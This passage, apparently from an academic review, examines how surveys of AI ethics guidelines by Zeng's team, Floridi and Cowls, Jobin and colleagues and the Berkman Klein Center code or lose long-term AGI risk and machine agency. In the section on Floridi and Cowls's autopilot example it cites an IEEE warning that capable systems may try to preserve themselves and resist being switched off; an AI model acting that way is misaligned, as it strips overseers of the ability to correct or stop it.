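- AGI and superintelligence should follow human moral principles as far as possible and comply with the law. They should neither harm humans nor stand by while humans come to harm. They should also protect their own existence, as long as this does not endanger others.
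- Humans should not do to AI what they would not want AI to do to them, and should respect its privacy. They should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for humanity's own benefit, except in the face of an extreme existential risk.

Machines are both moral agents and moral patients in this scheme, and humans must write new laws to suit a society with several kinds of members. The drafters also expect superintelligence to exceed humans in empathy and altruism, because they expect it to exceed humans in every cognitive ability. This does not follow, because a system could be very good at working out what people feel without caring about them. The IEEE committee had also warned in 2016 about capable systems that pursue the wrong objective. The drafters ask for legal and other constraints as well, so they do not rely on superintelligence being altruistic.

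Under the 2018 keyword rule, this document would get one mark for AGI/ASI, as OpenAI's Charter does. OpenAI wrote about making AGI safe for people, while Zeng, Lu and Sun also wrote about people's obligations to AGI, and the mark would not show this difference.

### The growing collection and its later readers

By April 2019, users of the *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* website could compare documents by keyword, topic and paragraph. The paragraph search lists principles with similar meanings, so readers can use it to look for passages that share no keyword. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) counted at least 76 sets of principles worldwide by the end of October 2020. None covered more than 70% of what he called the "finer topics".

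In 2018 one document had covered all ten topics. If that document was still in the collection, the highest score fell from 100% to 70% or less because the topics were divided more finely, since adding documents cannot lower the highest score. The same document's coverage can therefore look more or less complete depending on how many topics the researchers use.

Two papers from 2025 show what can happen to the AGI category when other people use the project. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, describes a database of more than 100 documents and searches it for values that different cultures share. He names ten shared dimensions, based on what he calls his own interpretive reading of the project's keywords. AGI is not one of them. The closest is "long-term responsibility", which could just as well include climate change or obligations to future generations. He gives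 no counts, so readers cannot tell how many documents support each dimension.

The counts would have been useful to Younas, who argues that the fear of AGI as an existential threat is prominent mainly in Western thought. He says many other traditions have stories of powerful beings who arrive without bringing disaster, and cites Islamic eschatology, Confucian ethics, and Indigenous American and African cosmologies. If he is right, non-Western issuers might mention the risks of AGI less often, and the project's data could help to test that. The project fits his argument poorly, because researchers in Beijing gave AGI a category and then complained that most documents, many of them Western, ignored it.

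*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) omits the AGI category from its account of the project. It says the project identified eight common principles, including "professional responsibility" and "human control of technology". Neither is among the ten topics of 2018, and the full list of eight matches the themes that Fjeld and colleagues used at the Berkman Klein Center, so the paper probably confuses the two inventories. A reader who relied on it would conclude that the Beijing team had no category for AGI.

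## Floridi and Cowls (2019): long-term risk placed under "do no harm"

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, wanted one short list that could stand in for many, whereas Zeng and his colleagues thought that people should combine guideline documents. Floridi and Cowls took 47 principles from six documents and sorted them under five headings, four of which come from medical ethics. None of the headings is about AGI or superintelligence. They put some of the Asilomar principles on long-term risk under "non-maleficence", the duty to do no harm, next to privacy and security.

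Floridi and Cowls, both at the Oxford Internet Institute, worried that there were too many lists of AI ethics principles. The lists would be repetitive if they were similar and confusing if they differed. The worst outcome, in their view, would be a "market for principles", in which an organisation picks the list that suits it.

### The six documents and the number 47

The framework has three versions. Cowls and Floridi's *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, a working paper from June 2018, compared five documents containing 44 principles in total. In November 2018, *AI4People*, by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, added a sixth document and three principles, for a total of 47. AI4People was also a European forum on the social impact of AI, with Floridi as chair of its scientific committee and Cowls as rapporteur. The 2019 paper repeats much of the analysis word for word but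 shortens it, omitting some important parts.

The six documents are:

- the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 (18 of the 23)
- the Montreal Declaration, in its first version of November 2017
- the general principles from the second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, December 2017
- a statement of March 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a European Commission body
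- five principles for an AI code from a House of Lords committee, April 2018
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, researchers and campaign groups (three of the eight)

The numbers are consistent. Asilomar, the House of Lords and the Partnership supply 26 of the 47 principles, which leaves 21 for the other three documents. (The Berkman Klein Center's study coincidentally also arrived at 47 principles.) Floridi and Cowls write that their five headings capture all 47, but that total excludes five Asilomar principles and five of the Partnership's tenets, which they had set aside.

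Floridi and Cowls left out Asilomar's five "research issues" because these concern the practicalities of AI development in universities and industry. That description only loosely fits principle 2, which includes the question of what legal and ethical status AI should have, and principle 5, which asks developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. They kept all five of Asilomar's longer-term principles, which made up more than a tenth of all the principles in their material. Long-term risk was therefore well represented there, and most of its loss in the framework came from how they sorted the principles.

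### Four headings from medicine and a fifth

The four borrowed principles are standard in bioethics, where they guide decisions about patients. Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means not doing harm. Autonomy is the patient's right to decide about treatment, and justice usually concerns the fair distribution of care. Floridi and Cowls chose them because they think bioethics is the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics, since both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments.

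The fifth principle, "explicability", covers how an AI system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi and Cowls added it because all six documents include a requirement of this kind and bioethics has no equivalent. Their coding was therefore mostly deductive, with only this heading drawn from the texts. There was much less reason to give long-term risk its own heading, since only Asilomar discussed it at any length. It also already seemed to fit under "do no harm", because extinction is a harm.

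The headings are not sharply separated, though. *P4AI* (2021), a proposal to add enforcement to the bioethics principles, defines beneficence as including an obligation to prevent harm, and non-maleficence as not causing it. On those definitions, a company that makes its own AI safe practises non-maleficence, while one that helps protect the world from other people's AI practises beneficence. Asilomar principle 21, on planning for existential risks, could go under either heading.

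Bias is another example. Floridi and Cowls discuss it under justice, but *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) puts discriminatory bias under non-maleficence, partly because it is more practical to address there. The House of Lords principle that AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people is under autonomy in Floridi and Cowls's framework, although it is plainly about harm too. Two careful coders could easily sort the 47 principles differently. Floridi and Cowls do not list where they placed each principle, so readers have to infer this from the quoted examples.

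### What became of "capability caution"

The relevant section of the 2019 paper is headed "Non-Maleficence: Privacy, Security and 'Capability Caution'". Privacy is a principle in five of the six documents, but "Capability Caution" is the title of a single Asilomar principle, so the heading gives it considerable prominence.

Its meaning was less well preserved. Asilomar principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. It is advice about what to believe and does not ask anyone to limit anything. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, explained for the Future of Life Institute that until there is evidence about what AI can achieve, it is safer to assume no upper limit and plan accordingly.

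Some people liked the principle because they were hopeful about AI. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM Research, told Conn that he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". His IBM colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what AI could do to support human intelligence. Rossi later sat on the AI4People committee and co-wrote its report.

In that report, Floridi and colleagues wrote that Asilomar cites the need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities". They took "caution" from the principle's title and the rest from the end of its sentence, leaving out the words in between about avoiding strong assumptions. Readers who don't know the original will probably take this as a warning that AI could become too capable, especially as it comes straight after two threats in a paragraph on misuse. In 2019, Floridi and Cowls cut this fragment. They kept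 the phrase "capability caution" in the heading but did not explain it anywhere in the text.

So neither version calls for limits on AI's capabilities, but the later one omits the advice about assumptions and therefore sounds like a call for restraint. *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones*, a later paper that draws on the AI4People report, presents capability caution as a way to minimise harms from medical drones, including loss of privacy and jobs. This use of the phrase has nothing to do with forecasting how capable AI will become.

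Putting principle 19 under non-maleficence is defensible. People who are sure that AI will never be very capable will not prepare for the possibility, and others may be harmed if they are wrong. But this defence depends on the content of the principle, which the 2019 paper does not give.

Both the report and the 2019 paper represent Asilomar more accurately on recursive self-improvement, which they list among the threats it warns about. But principle 22 applies only where the improvement could be rapid, and it requires strict controls, not a ban. A laboratory that built a self-improving system under such controls would comply with the principle, yet according to the synthesis it would be doing what the principles warn against.

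The word "misuse" also fits badly, because Floridi and colleagues use it for deliberate harm and "overuse" for accidental harm. Well-meaning developers who lost control of a self-improving system would not have misused it. The same passage mentions the threat of an "AI arms race" but omits that the Asilomar principle is about lethal autonomous weapons. Readers could take it to mean a race between AI developers, which is the subject of principle 5, but the synthesis had excluded that principle.

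The longer-term principles as a group ended up in different places:

| Asilomar principle | 2018 report | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 19, Capability Caution | Under non-maleficence, quoted in part | In the heading on non-maleficence only |
| 20, Importance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 21, Risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Under non-maleficence, as a threat | Under non-maleficence, as a threat |
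| 23, Common Good | Under beneficence, title only | Under beneficence, title only |

In the synthesis, principle 23, on superintelligence, is an example of the general wish for AI to serve the common good, alongside the similar phrase from the House of Lords. Neither the report nor the 2019 paper contains the words "superintelligence" or "existential". Principle 21, the only one of the 47 that names existential risk, presumably falls under non-maleficence, but readers can't verify this.

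### Frankenstein or his monster

After reviewing the documents' warnings, Floridi and Cowls remark that it is not entirely clear whether the warnings are meant to stop the people who develop AI from doing harm or the technology itself, or, as they put it, whether to guard against Frankenstein or his monster.

The documents are perhaps less confused than this suggests. The Montreal Declaration asks developers to take responsibility for the risks of their innovations, and the Partnership wants AI to operate "within secure constraints". The second describes how a machine should behave, but such a rule can still be addressed to people, as a speed limit for trains is addressed to drivers and railway companies.

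Floridi and colleagues partly answered this in 2018, writing that it "need not be an either/or question" because the point is to prevent harm, whether it comes from human intentions or from the unpredicted behaviour of machines. That is sensible advice for an engineer, who can take precautions against both, but it does not settle whether a machine could itself follow a moral rule or deserve blame for breaking one. Floridi and colleagues conceded that questions of agency, intent and control become "knottier" in their discussion of autonomy.

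In 2019, Floridi and Cowls dropped the partial answer and went directly from Frankenstein's monster to the claim that autonomy is central to the problem. Patients usually lose their autonomy against their will, for example when they are too ill to decide, whereas people who use AI give up some of their decisions willingly. Floridi and Cowls conclude that human autonomy should be promoted and machine autonomy restricted. Humans should choose which decisions to delegate and be able to take them back, as a pilot does by turning off the autopilot. Floridi and Cowls call this "meta-autonomy" or a "decide-to-delegate" model.

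This settles who should hold the power to decide, but not who has the duty not to do harm, which was the question. A hospital may properly delegate a decision to a machine, keep the power to overrule it, and still not know whether the hospital, the manufacturer or the machine did wrong when a patient suffers. The autopilot example also assumes that the switch works. IEEE's committee on AGI warned in 2016 that sufficiently capable systems are likely to try to preserve themselves. Keeping delegation reversible for such systems is a technical problem that a principle cannot solve.

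The three versions come closer to an answer when they discuss explicability, but they differ. In June 2018, Cowls and Floridi wanted to hold the technology accountable, "including its human developers and deployers", which seems to count the machine among those who must answer for harm. By November, Floridi and colleagues had corrected this to the technology "or, more accurately, the people and organisations developing and deploying it". They also recommended a system of redress that allocates accountability to humans, organisations or both. The 2019 paper states only that "we must know whom to hold accountable". A coder reading the November report would record that it rejects machine accountability, while one reading the 2019 paper would probably record no position.

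The medical analogy suggests that Floridi and Cowls never seriously meant to blame the machine. They ask whether humans are the patient who receives AI as a treatment or the doctor who prescribes it, and answer that it depends on which humans, because a small fraction of humanity develops the technology for almost everyone else. In either case, AI is the treatment, and people don't instruct a treatment to do no harm.

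### What five headings gain and lose

A list of five principles is easy to remember and gives lawmakers and product designers common terms. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) argue in *From What to How* that a shared framework works as a benchmark for communicating expectations and evaluating results. It may also make it harder for organisations to pick whichever principles justify what they already do. A broad duty to do no harm also covers harms nobody has thought of yet, so the list doesn't need to change when a new one appears. Morley and colleagues admit that the consensus behind the framework is "fragile", because the documents use different terms, possibly with different meanings.

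Placing long-term risk under "do no harm" puts a leaked medical record, a hacked system and human extinction in one category, although they differ enormously in scale and in whether anyone could repair the damage. In Floridi and Cowls's table of which principles each document contains, 27 of the 30 cells for the six documents they analysed have a mark. Asilomar gets all five marks, and so does the House of Lords list, which does not mention superintelligence. A finer scheme would have separated these two documents. Roger Clarke, for instance, scored 22 documents, including at least four of these six, by how many of 50 principles each reflected.

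Summaries can also easily narrow broad headings. Morley and colleagues reduce non-maleficence to AI that is "robust and secure". Their comparison of five recent documents includes a March 2019 version of the framework, co-written by Floridi, that mentions only privacy and security under this heading. It also covers only the research and development part of the Beijing principles, so "Long-term Planning" does not appear. Someone who knew the framework only from this comparison would not learn that it had ever included a warning about self-improving AI.

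Floridi and Cowls add that all five principles occur in three later documents: the AI4People report, the European expert group's guidelines and the OECD's recommendation on AI, which 42 countries have adopted. This is good evidence of the framework's influence, but it does little to show that independent groups reached the same conclusions. The AI4People report is Floridi and Cowls's own earlier work. Floridi also belonged to the expert group, which largely adopted the framework and whose guidelines influenced the OECD. Floridi and Cowls disclose these connections.

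The overlap extends to the other inventories. Effy Vayena, who co-wrote the AI4People report, also co-wrote the 84-document review by Jobin and colleagues, in which non-maleficence is again a theme. Floridi and Cowls also note that Hagendorff's evaluation includes their set of principles in its sample, so their summary of six guideline documents was itself coded as a guideline document.

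## Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019): eleven principles from 84 documents

Jobin and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, drew their categories from the texts, whereas Floridi and Cowls had most of their headings before they began sorting principles. The 84 documents Jobin and colleagues studied include the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's Charter, two versions of IEEE's guidelines and several texts that debate whether a machine can be responsible for harm. Yet none of their eleven principles is about long-term risk or machine agency, and their results contain only traces of either subject.

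### The search

Scholarly databases do not index AI guidelines, so the team designed its own search by adapting a standard protocol for systematic reviews. The researchers first found 27 documents through four web pages that collect links on AI ethics and policy. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", using private browsing so that their earlier searches would not affect the results. They found 13 more documents in the first 30 results for each phrase and another 15 in results 31 to 200. They found 17 more through the reference lists of the documents they already had. Finally, they added 12 that appeared while they were working, up to 23 April 2019.

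This search was not biased against long-term risk, since two of the four link pages belonged to the Future of Life Institute, which had published the Asilomar principles. But it closed a month before the Beijing AI Principles came out, so it excluded them. The corpus also lacks IEEE's 2016 draft, which has a chapter on AGI.

A document qualified if it came from an institution, dealt with AI, recommended a course of action on ethical grounds, and was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers spoke. Documents on robotics qualified if they treated AI as part of the subject. This rule added the British research council's principles of robotics, which Zeng and his colleagues had left out, and gave this corpus more material on machine responsibility than theirs.

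According to their supplement, the researchers considered only one section of each of five long reports, such as the proposed AI code in the House of Lords report. For most other documents, the supplement just lists the part that contains the guidelines. This is the list of recommendations in the 2016 US government report and a section on ethical principles in the EU expert group's guidelines. If the coders kept to these parts, they could not have coded the US report's discussion of superintelligence or the expert group's footnote on AGI, which appear elsewhere in the documents.

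### From 3,457 codes to eleven principles

One researcher tagged all the relevant text in the documents, attaching 3,457 codes. About a third of these, 1,180, concerned ethical principles. The rest covered topics such as data, testing, risks, the people involved and ways of putting guidelines into practice.

Two researchers then grouped the codes into themes in two rounds, using ethical headings from moral philosophy, which produced thirteen ethical categories. The team merged two of these, which it does not name, into others with similar meanings. Two researchers with expertise in ethics checked the categories for consistency.

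The paper describes the coding as independent work by two people, but according to its detailed account, only one person did the first tagging. A second researcher can object to a heading, but is unlikely to notice a passage that the first one failed to tag. The team doesn't report how often the two coders agreed, or any procedure for settling disagreements. For its final check it used "reflective equilibrium", a method from moral philosophy that adjusts general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. This helps to decide what a category should contain, but doesn't show whether another team would have put the same passages into it.

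| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Codes included |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure, showing |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | justice, fairness, consistency, inclusion, equality, equity, bias, discrimination, diversity, plurality, accessibility, reversibility, remedy, redress, challenge, access and distribution |
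| Non-maleficence | 60 | non-maleficence, security, safety, harm, protection, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity, non-subversion |
| Responsibility | 60 | responsibility, accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | privacy, personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | benefits, beneficence, well-being, peace, social good, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | freedom, autonomy, consent, choice, self-determination, liberty, empowerment |
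| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | sustainability, environment (nature), energy, energy resources |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | solidarity, social security, cohesion |

These counts are the same in the June 2019 preprint and the September journal article. Most changes between the two are small. The team reassigned a foundation from the United Kingdom to the United States, so the first lost a document and the second gained one. Some claims became more cautious. In the preprint, "most sources" explicitly mention that AI has both civilian and military uses or imply that some damage may be unavoidable. In the article, "several" sources do the first and "many" do the second.

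### The remains of long-term risk

None of the codes under non-maleficence mentions extinction, though that is the obvious place for a warning about it. According to the review, harm in the documents mainly means discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily harm. Less common interpretations include the loss of trust or skills and "negative impacts on long-term social well-being". Jobin and colleagues cite only the second version of IEEE's guidelines for this last phrase, which could cover almost any slow social change. The words "existential risk" appear only in the name of a Cambridge research centre that helped to publish a report on the malicious use of AI.

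One of the codes, "non-subversion", is also the title of Asilomar principle 17. Under this principle, the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should respect and improve the social and civic processes that a healthy society depends on, not subvert them. The principle concerns very capable AI, but the danger is political. The word is so unusual that it probably came from Asilomar, which would mean that a single document could add a label to the published list.

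The review has a numbered reference for nearly every claim, so readers can trace what the team took from each document.

| Document | What Jobin and colleagues cite it for |
|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Transparency as a way to reduce harm; misuse such as hacking; cooperation; mitigation of risks; an "arms race" (article only); privacy; economic prosperity; benefits for "as many people as possible" |
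| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | Industry standards; an "arms race" (article only); benefits for "humanity"; less concentration of power; fewer conflicts of interest |
| IEEE, version 2, 2017 | Many points, including discrimination, loss of skills, long-term social well-being, liability, the responsibility of designers and the alignment of AI with human values |
| IEEE, first edition, 2019 | General calls for safety and security; human well-being; the environment; access to data; control over personal information; sustainable systems |

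The review's entry on mitigation probably draws on Asilomar principle 21, on catastrophic and existential risks, because it is the only one of the 23 that asks for "mitigation efforts". It supports one word of a sentence saying that if damage is unavoidable, people should assess, reduce and mitigate the risks. Five other documents support the same word, including a statement on AI in radiology and a World Economic Forum paper on discrimination by machine learning systems. The sentence is a poor fit for extinction, which nobody wants to accept as unavoidable and then try to limit.

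The other four longer-term principles do not recognisably appear in the review. Under Principle 23, superintelligence should benefit all of humanity, but Asilomar is not among the six documents that the review cites for the view that AI should benefit "humanity". OpenAI's Charter is among them, but nothing in the review indicates that the Charter is about AGI. Someone who knew it only from these citations would think that OpenAI worried mostly about monopolies and conflicts of interest.

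The article comes closest to a warning about AGI when it reports that some documents "guard against the dynamics of an 'arms race'", a phrase that is not in the preprint. It cites Asilomar, OpenAI and the government office Smart Dubai. The phrase covers both Asilomar's principle on autonomous weapons and OpenAI's worry about a race towards AGI. Because it comes directly after a remark on military uses of AI, most readers will think of weapons.

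The supplement also lists "arms race" as a theme, in a group on risks that includes malfunction, misuse, deception, discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and a general theme called "risks". This group is separate from the eleven ethical principles, and the team published no counts for it. The coders may well have tagged principle 21 of the Asilomar principles under "risks". If so, its warning about extinction is in the data, but among the two-thirds of the codes that were left out of the table of principles.

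The review places the alignment of AI with human values under beneficence, as a way of promoting good. It cites Smart Dubai and the second version of IEEE's guidelines for this, but not Asilomar, whose tenth principle is titled "Value Alignment". The omission doesn't prove that the coders overlooked that principle, because the review doesn't always cite every document it counts. Under dignity, for example, it counts 13 documents and cites 11. The placement matters more than the omission, because people who worry about superintelligence see alignment mainly as a way to prevent a disaster, and the review puts that danger and its best-known remedy under different headings.

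### One document against six

Machine agency appears in a single sentence under responsibility, the one on whether AI should be accountable in a human-like manner or only humans can ultimately be responsible. Jobin and colleagues cite one document for human-like accountability, Sage's principles of 2017. For human responsibility alone, they cite six:

- the position on robotics and AI of a working group of the Greens in the EU, 2016
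- the British research council's principles of robotics
- UNI Global Union's ten principles, 2017
- a report on robot ethics by COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, 2017
- a paper on business ethics and AI by Britain's Institute of Business Ethics, 2018
- the Australian government's discussion paper on an ethics framework for AI, 2019

The British experts and UNI both explicitly rule out responsible robots, so those citations are sound. The citation of Sage is fair too, since the company wants AI to be accountable "just like humans". But *Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business* (2017) also compares AI with "expert" professions, whose members may not become "too clever to be accountable". Sage may only have meant that an AI system's work, like an accountant's, should be open to checks. If so, Sage could agree with UNI that a human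 has to answer for an injury, and the disagreement would be partly about what "accountable" means.

The ratio of one to six also poorly reflects opinion in the corpus, because the sentence omits other documents that take a position on the question. Article 9 of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's guidelines requires AI to follow the guidelines as the society's members do. Jobin and colleagues cite these guidelines in the same paragraph, but only for whistleblowing, integrity and the responsibility of developers.

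The supplement partly reflects Article 9 in its column on each document's intended audience. The entry for the Japanese society is "self (incl AI)", so someone on the team noticed that the guidelines also address machines. The entry for a draft from a Japanese government institute is "systems and developers". The main text presumably counts the society's guidelines among the 24 documents addressed to people within the issuer's own sphere, such as its members or employees, and doesn't mention machines as an audience.

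The corpus also contains the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the basis for the February 2017 resolution on "electronic persons". Under one of the report's recitals, those who develop and sell AI must be prepared to accept legal liability for the quality of their technology. Although the report is about who should pay for harm caused by robots, the review cites it only for fair access to the benefits of AI and for trustworthy "design principles". The report would not have fitted neatly on either side of the disagreement, because the Parliament insisted that humans be responsible, but only for the time being.

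Two remarks elsewhere in the review bear on whether a machine could be wronged. The section on dignity includes the claim that robots have none, taken from the COMEST report, which is also one of the six documents cited on responsibility. The section on beneficence lists who and what AI should benefit, according to various documents. The list includes the Montreal Declaration's "all sentient creatures", along with "the planet" and the environment, without any comment on machines.

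### How much the counts can support

Five principles appear in more than half of the documents, and Jobin and colleagues see an "emerging convergence" around them. They also stress that the documents differ over what each principle means, why it matters, what or whom it applies to and how to put it into practice. For example, Sage and UNI are presumably both among the 60 documents counted under responsibility, although the review cites them for opposite views on whether AI should be accountable.

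The corpus also contains fewer independent opinions than documents. It includes three reports by the AI Now Institute, two US government reports from the same month, two versions of IEEE's guidelines, and the AI4People report along with all six documents that Floridi and his colleagues combined in it. Including them all fit the team's aim of mapping existing guidelines, but it means the 73 documents that mention transparency reflect fewer than 73 independent judgments that it is important.

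Comparisons between principles depend on how the codes are grouped. Non-maleficence appears in 60 documents and beneficence in 41, from which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena infer that issuers are preoccupied with preventing harm. They suggest that people generally give more weight to bad things than to good ones, or that issuers want to keep developers in check. Either may be true, but part of the gap comes from the grouping. Non-maleficence includes "security", which a company might mention only because it wants to protect its data. A separate theme for security, which many teams would find natural, would have narrowed or closed the gap.

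The team also uses low counts to find neglected subjects. It calls sustainability, dignity and solidarity underrepresented and argues that more attention to them would make the debate more inclusive. Sustainability is a particular concern because AI uses so much energy. This is a sensible use of the table, but it works only for subjects that have a row. The table lists solidarity in 6 of the 84 documents. It has no row for long-term risk, so the same method could not identify that subject as neglected, however few documents discussed it.

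### The follow-up for the Council of Europe

Ienca and Vayena returned to the subject in *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), a provisional report for the Council of Europe's committee on AI. They reviewed 116 documents published up to February 2020. They drew on four existing collections, including their own and the Berkman Klein Center's, and searched the websites of 45 leading AI companies.

This time the categories came first. They sorted their codes into the eleven principles of 2019 and found that every code fitted. That is weak evidence that the list is complete, since a heading as broad as non-maleficence has room for any warning about harm. The results hardly moved:

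| Principle | 2019 review (of 84) | 2020 follow-up (of 116) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
| Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) |

Ienca and Vayena added an automated search to compare documents from different parts of the world. They turned the codes for each principle into search patterns, translated them into five other languages and counted a principle as present if a document matched its pattern at least once. This is close to the keyword method of Zeng and his colleagues and has the same weakness. For instance, the code "environment (nature)" includes the note in brackets because a human coder has to distinguish the natural environment from a business environment, which a simple search pattern can't do.

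They also set out to identify values that were rare "or missing" in the guidelines, and again name sustainability, dignity and solidarity. The report has no category for long-term risk and drops the article's phrase about an "arms race". It does mention "long-term implications" of AI, but these concern human labour.

On machine agency, the follow-up repeats the sentence about accountability almost word for word but omits the references, so readers cannot see that the 2019 review had cited one document on one side and six on the other. The remark on dignity became broader. The 2019 review cited a single document that denied robots dignity, while the 2020 follow-up attributes the view that dignity is a prerogative of humans to "soft law documents", meaning non-binding guidelines in general. The document cited in 2019 came from a UNESCO commission, so it did not qualify for the new corpus, from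 which Ienca and Vayena excluded documents by intergovernmental organisations. They cite no other document for the claim.

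## The Berkman Klein map (2020): "long-term effects" as a professional duty

The review by Jobin and her colleagues had no category for the distant future. The Berkman Klein Center's study has one, "Consideration of Long Term Effects", but lists it under Professional Responsibility rather than safety. The label would fit a warning about superintelligence or a reminder to think about next decade's labour market equally well.

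### How the team built the map

In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalls asking "what were the big outliers?" The study is much better suited to finding what the documents share than to finding outliers. Its subtitle begins "Mapping Consensus", and Fjeld and colleagues call its eight themes a "normative core". They hoped the study would push a fractured global conversation towards consensus.

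The Berkman Klein map covers 36 documents chosen for influence and variety, so its percentages describe a selection of prominent texts and are not estimates for the whole field. Each document accounts for almost three percentage points. The selection includes the Asilomar and Beijing principles and IEEE's guidelines. It omits OpenAI's Charter, which is entirely about AGI, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's guidelines, which require AI itself to follow ethical rules.

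The researchers coded the texts by hand. After about twenty documents, they merged their codes into a list of 47 principles, which they grouped under the eight themes. They made few changes after that because work on the chart of the results had already begun.

A draft of the chart was online by June 2019. In *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*, Hilligoss (2019) reported that the team had 32 documents and up to 80 data points on each, including the issuer, date, intended audience and geographical scope. All eight themes already had the names used in the final version of January 2020. Hilligoss invited comments on the draft and promised to publish the dataset and a white paper that summer.

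Two documents probably came out too late to have much influence on the list. The Beijing principles came out less than two weeks before the draft was announced, and China's national principles appeared when the themes were already public. Both are in the final corpus, and both end with a principle on advanced AI. If the team had still been adding categories freely, these two documents and the Asilomar principles might together have justified a category for very capable AI.

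There was a practical reason to stop adding principles, since a 48th would have meant rereading every document already coded to check for the new subject. A fixed list also treats early and late documents alike. But it is more likely to miss subjects that few issuers raise, because a reader may not recognise a pattern in them until late in the corpus.

### What the selection rules removed

The team coded only statements about what people ought to do, and only those in a document's list of principles. It excluded descriptions of risk and bare calls for research. These rules make sense in a study of principles, because a government report may describe dozens of dangers without committing anyone to act on them, and coding every page of a long national strategy would give it an advantage over a one-page list.

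They can undercount long-term risk, though, because guideline authors often write about it in these ways. An issuer that is unsure whether superintelligence is possible tends to describe the possibility or ask for more research rather than lay down a rule.

The rule about pages would remove the US government report's discussion of superintelligence and the European expert group's footnote, which Jobin and her colleagues may also have missed in their coding. IEEE's 2019 edition lacks the AGI chapter, so it had hardly anything for the rule to remove.

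The final principle of the Beijing document is harder to code. Its first half, on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, might count as only a call for research, but its request for strategic designs is a recommendation about how to develop AI. A coder who followed the rules strictly could therefore keep the principle but exclude the half about those risks.

Most of Asilomar's longer-term principles would pass. Principles 21 and 22, for example, prescribe what people should do about existential risk and self-improving systems. The question in principle 2 about the legal and ethical status of AI would not pass, because the principle only recommends funding research on it.

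### The eight themes

| Theme | Share of the 36 documents | What its principles ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | AI that treats people fairly and does not discriminate |
| Privacy | 97% | Respect for privacy, and some control for people over their data |
| Accountability | 97% | A proper distribution of accountability for AI's effects, and remedies for harm |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | Systems that people can oversee and understand |
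| Safety and security | 81% | Systems that work as intended and resist attack |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | Integrity among the people who build and deploy AI, consultation, and planning for long-term effects |
| Human control of technology | 69% | Human review of important decisions |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | Purposes and methods that fit core human values and promote well-being |

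A document counts towards a theme if it contains any of that theme's principles. Professional responsibility also includes scientific integrity and collaboration among stakeholders, so a company's document can be counted in the 78% without containing anything about the future.

### Long-term effects and safety

"Consideration of Long Term Effects" is one of the map's 47 principles, which gives the distant future more space than it had in Floridi and Cowls's five headings or the eleven of Jobin and her colleagues. But the name does not mention how capable a system is or how bad its effects might be, and those effects could also be good, or slow and modest. A guideline about the loss of human skills over a generation satisfies this principle as well as one about preventing extinction. The number of documents coded under this principle is therefore an upper limit on how many the coders credited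 with long-term risk under it, and the true number may be much lower.

Placing "long-term effects" under professional responsibility makes foresight a duty of the people who design and deploy AI. This is reasonable for many social effects. For example, an engineer who builds a system for sorting job applications can ask what will happen if every employer uses it.

Treating long-term effects as a professional duty works less well for the dangers in the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's Charter. A conscientious engineer cannot alone prevent the race towards AGI that worries OpenAI, since a rival laboratory may go ahead anyway. Asilomar principle 23, which calls for superintelligence to benefit all of humanity, is addressed to states and organisations as much as to individuals. Both texts call for restraint between competitors, whereas a professional code mostly governs how people do their own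 jobs.

The other category that could include long-term risk is "Safety and Reliability", within the theme of safety and security. The theme covers whether systems perform as intended, so it could include the central problem in IEEE's 2016 draft, a capable system that pursues an imprecisely specified objective. But it also covers ordinary failures, such as a medical scanner that gives a wrong reading or a delivery robot that hits a wall. The 81% of documents counted under the theme include some that are concerned only with such failures and some that ask for protection against hackers.

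So the scheme separates when harm occurs from how a system fails. Someone who wants to count warnings about very capable AI would have to read the documents under both headings.

Sustainability raised a similar difficulty. Some readers complained that it is not one of the eight themes. The scheme has a principle called "environmental responsibility", but it comes under accountability, where a reader of the summary would not see it. Fjeld and her co-authors warn that their scheme is partial and subjective. That warning is especially relevant to subjects below the theme level, because most people who cite the study repeat only the eight names and their percentages.

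### Where machine agency could have gone

None of the eight themes is about machines as moral agents. Three places in the scheme come near the subject.

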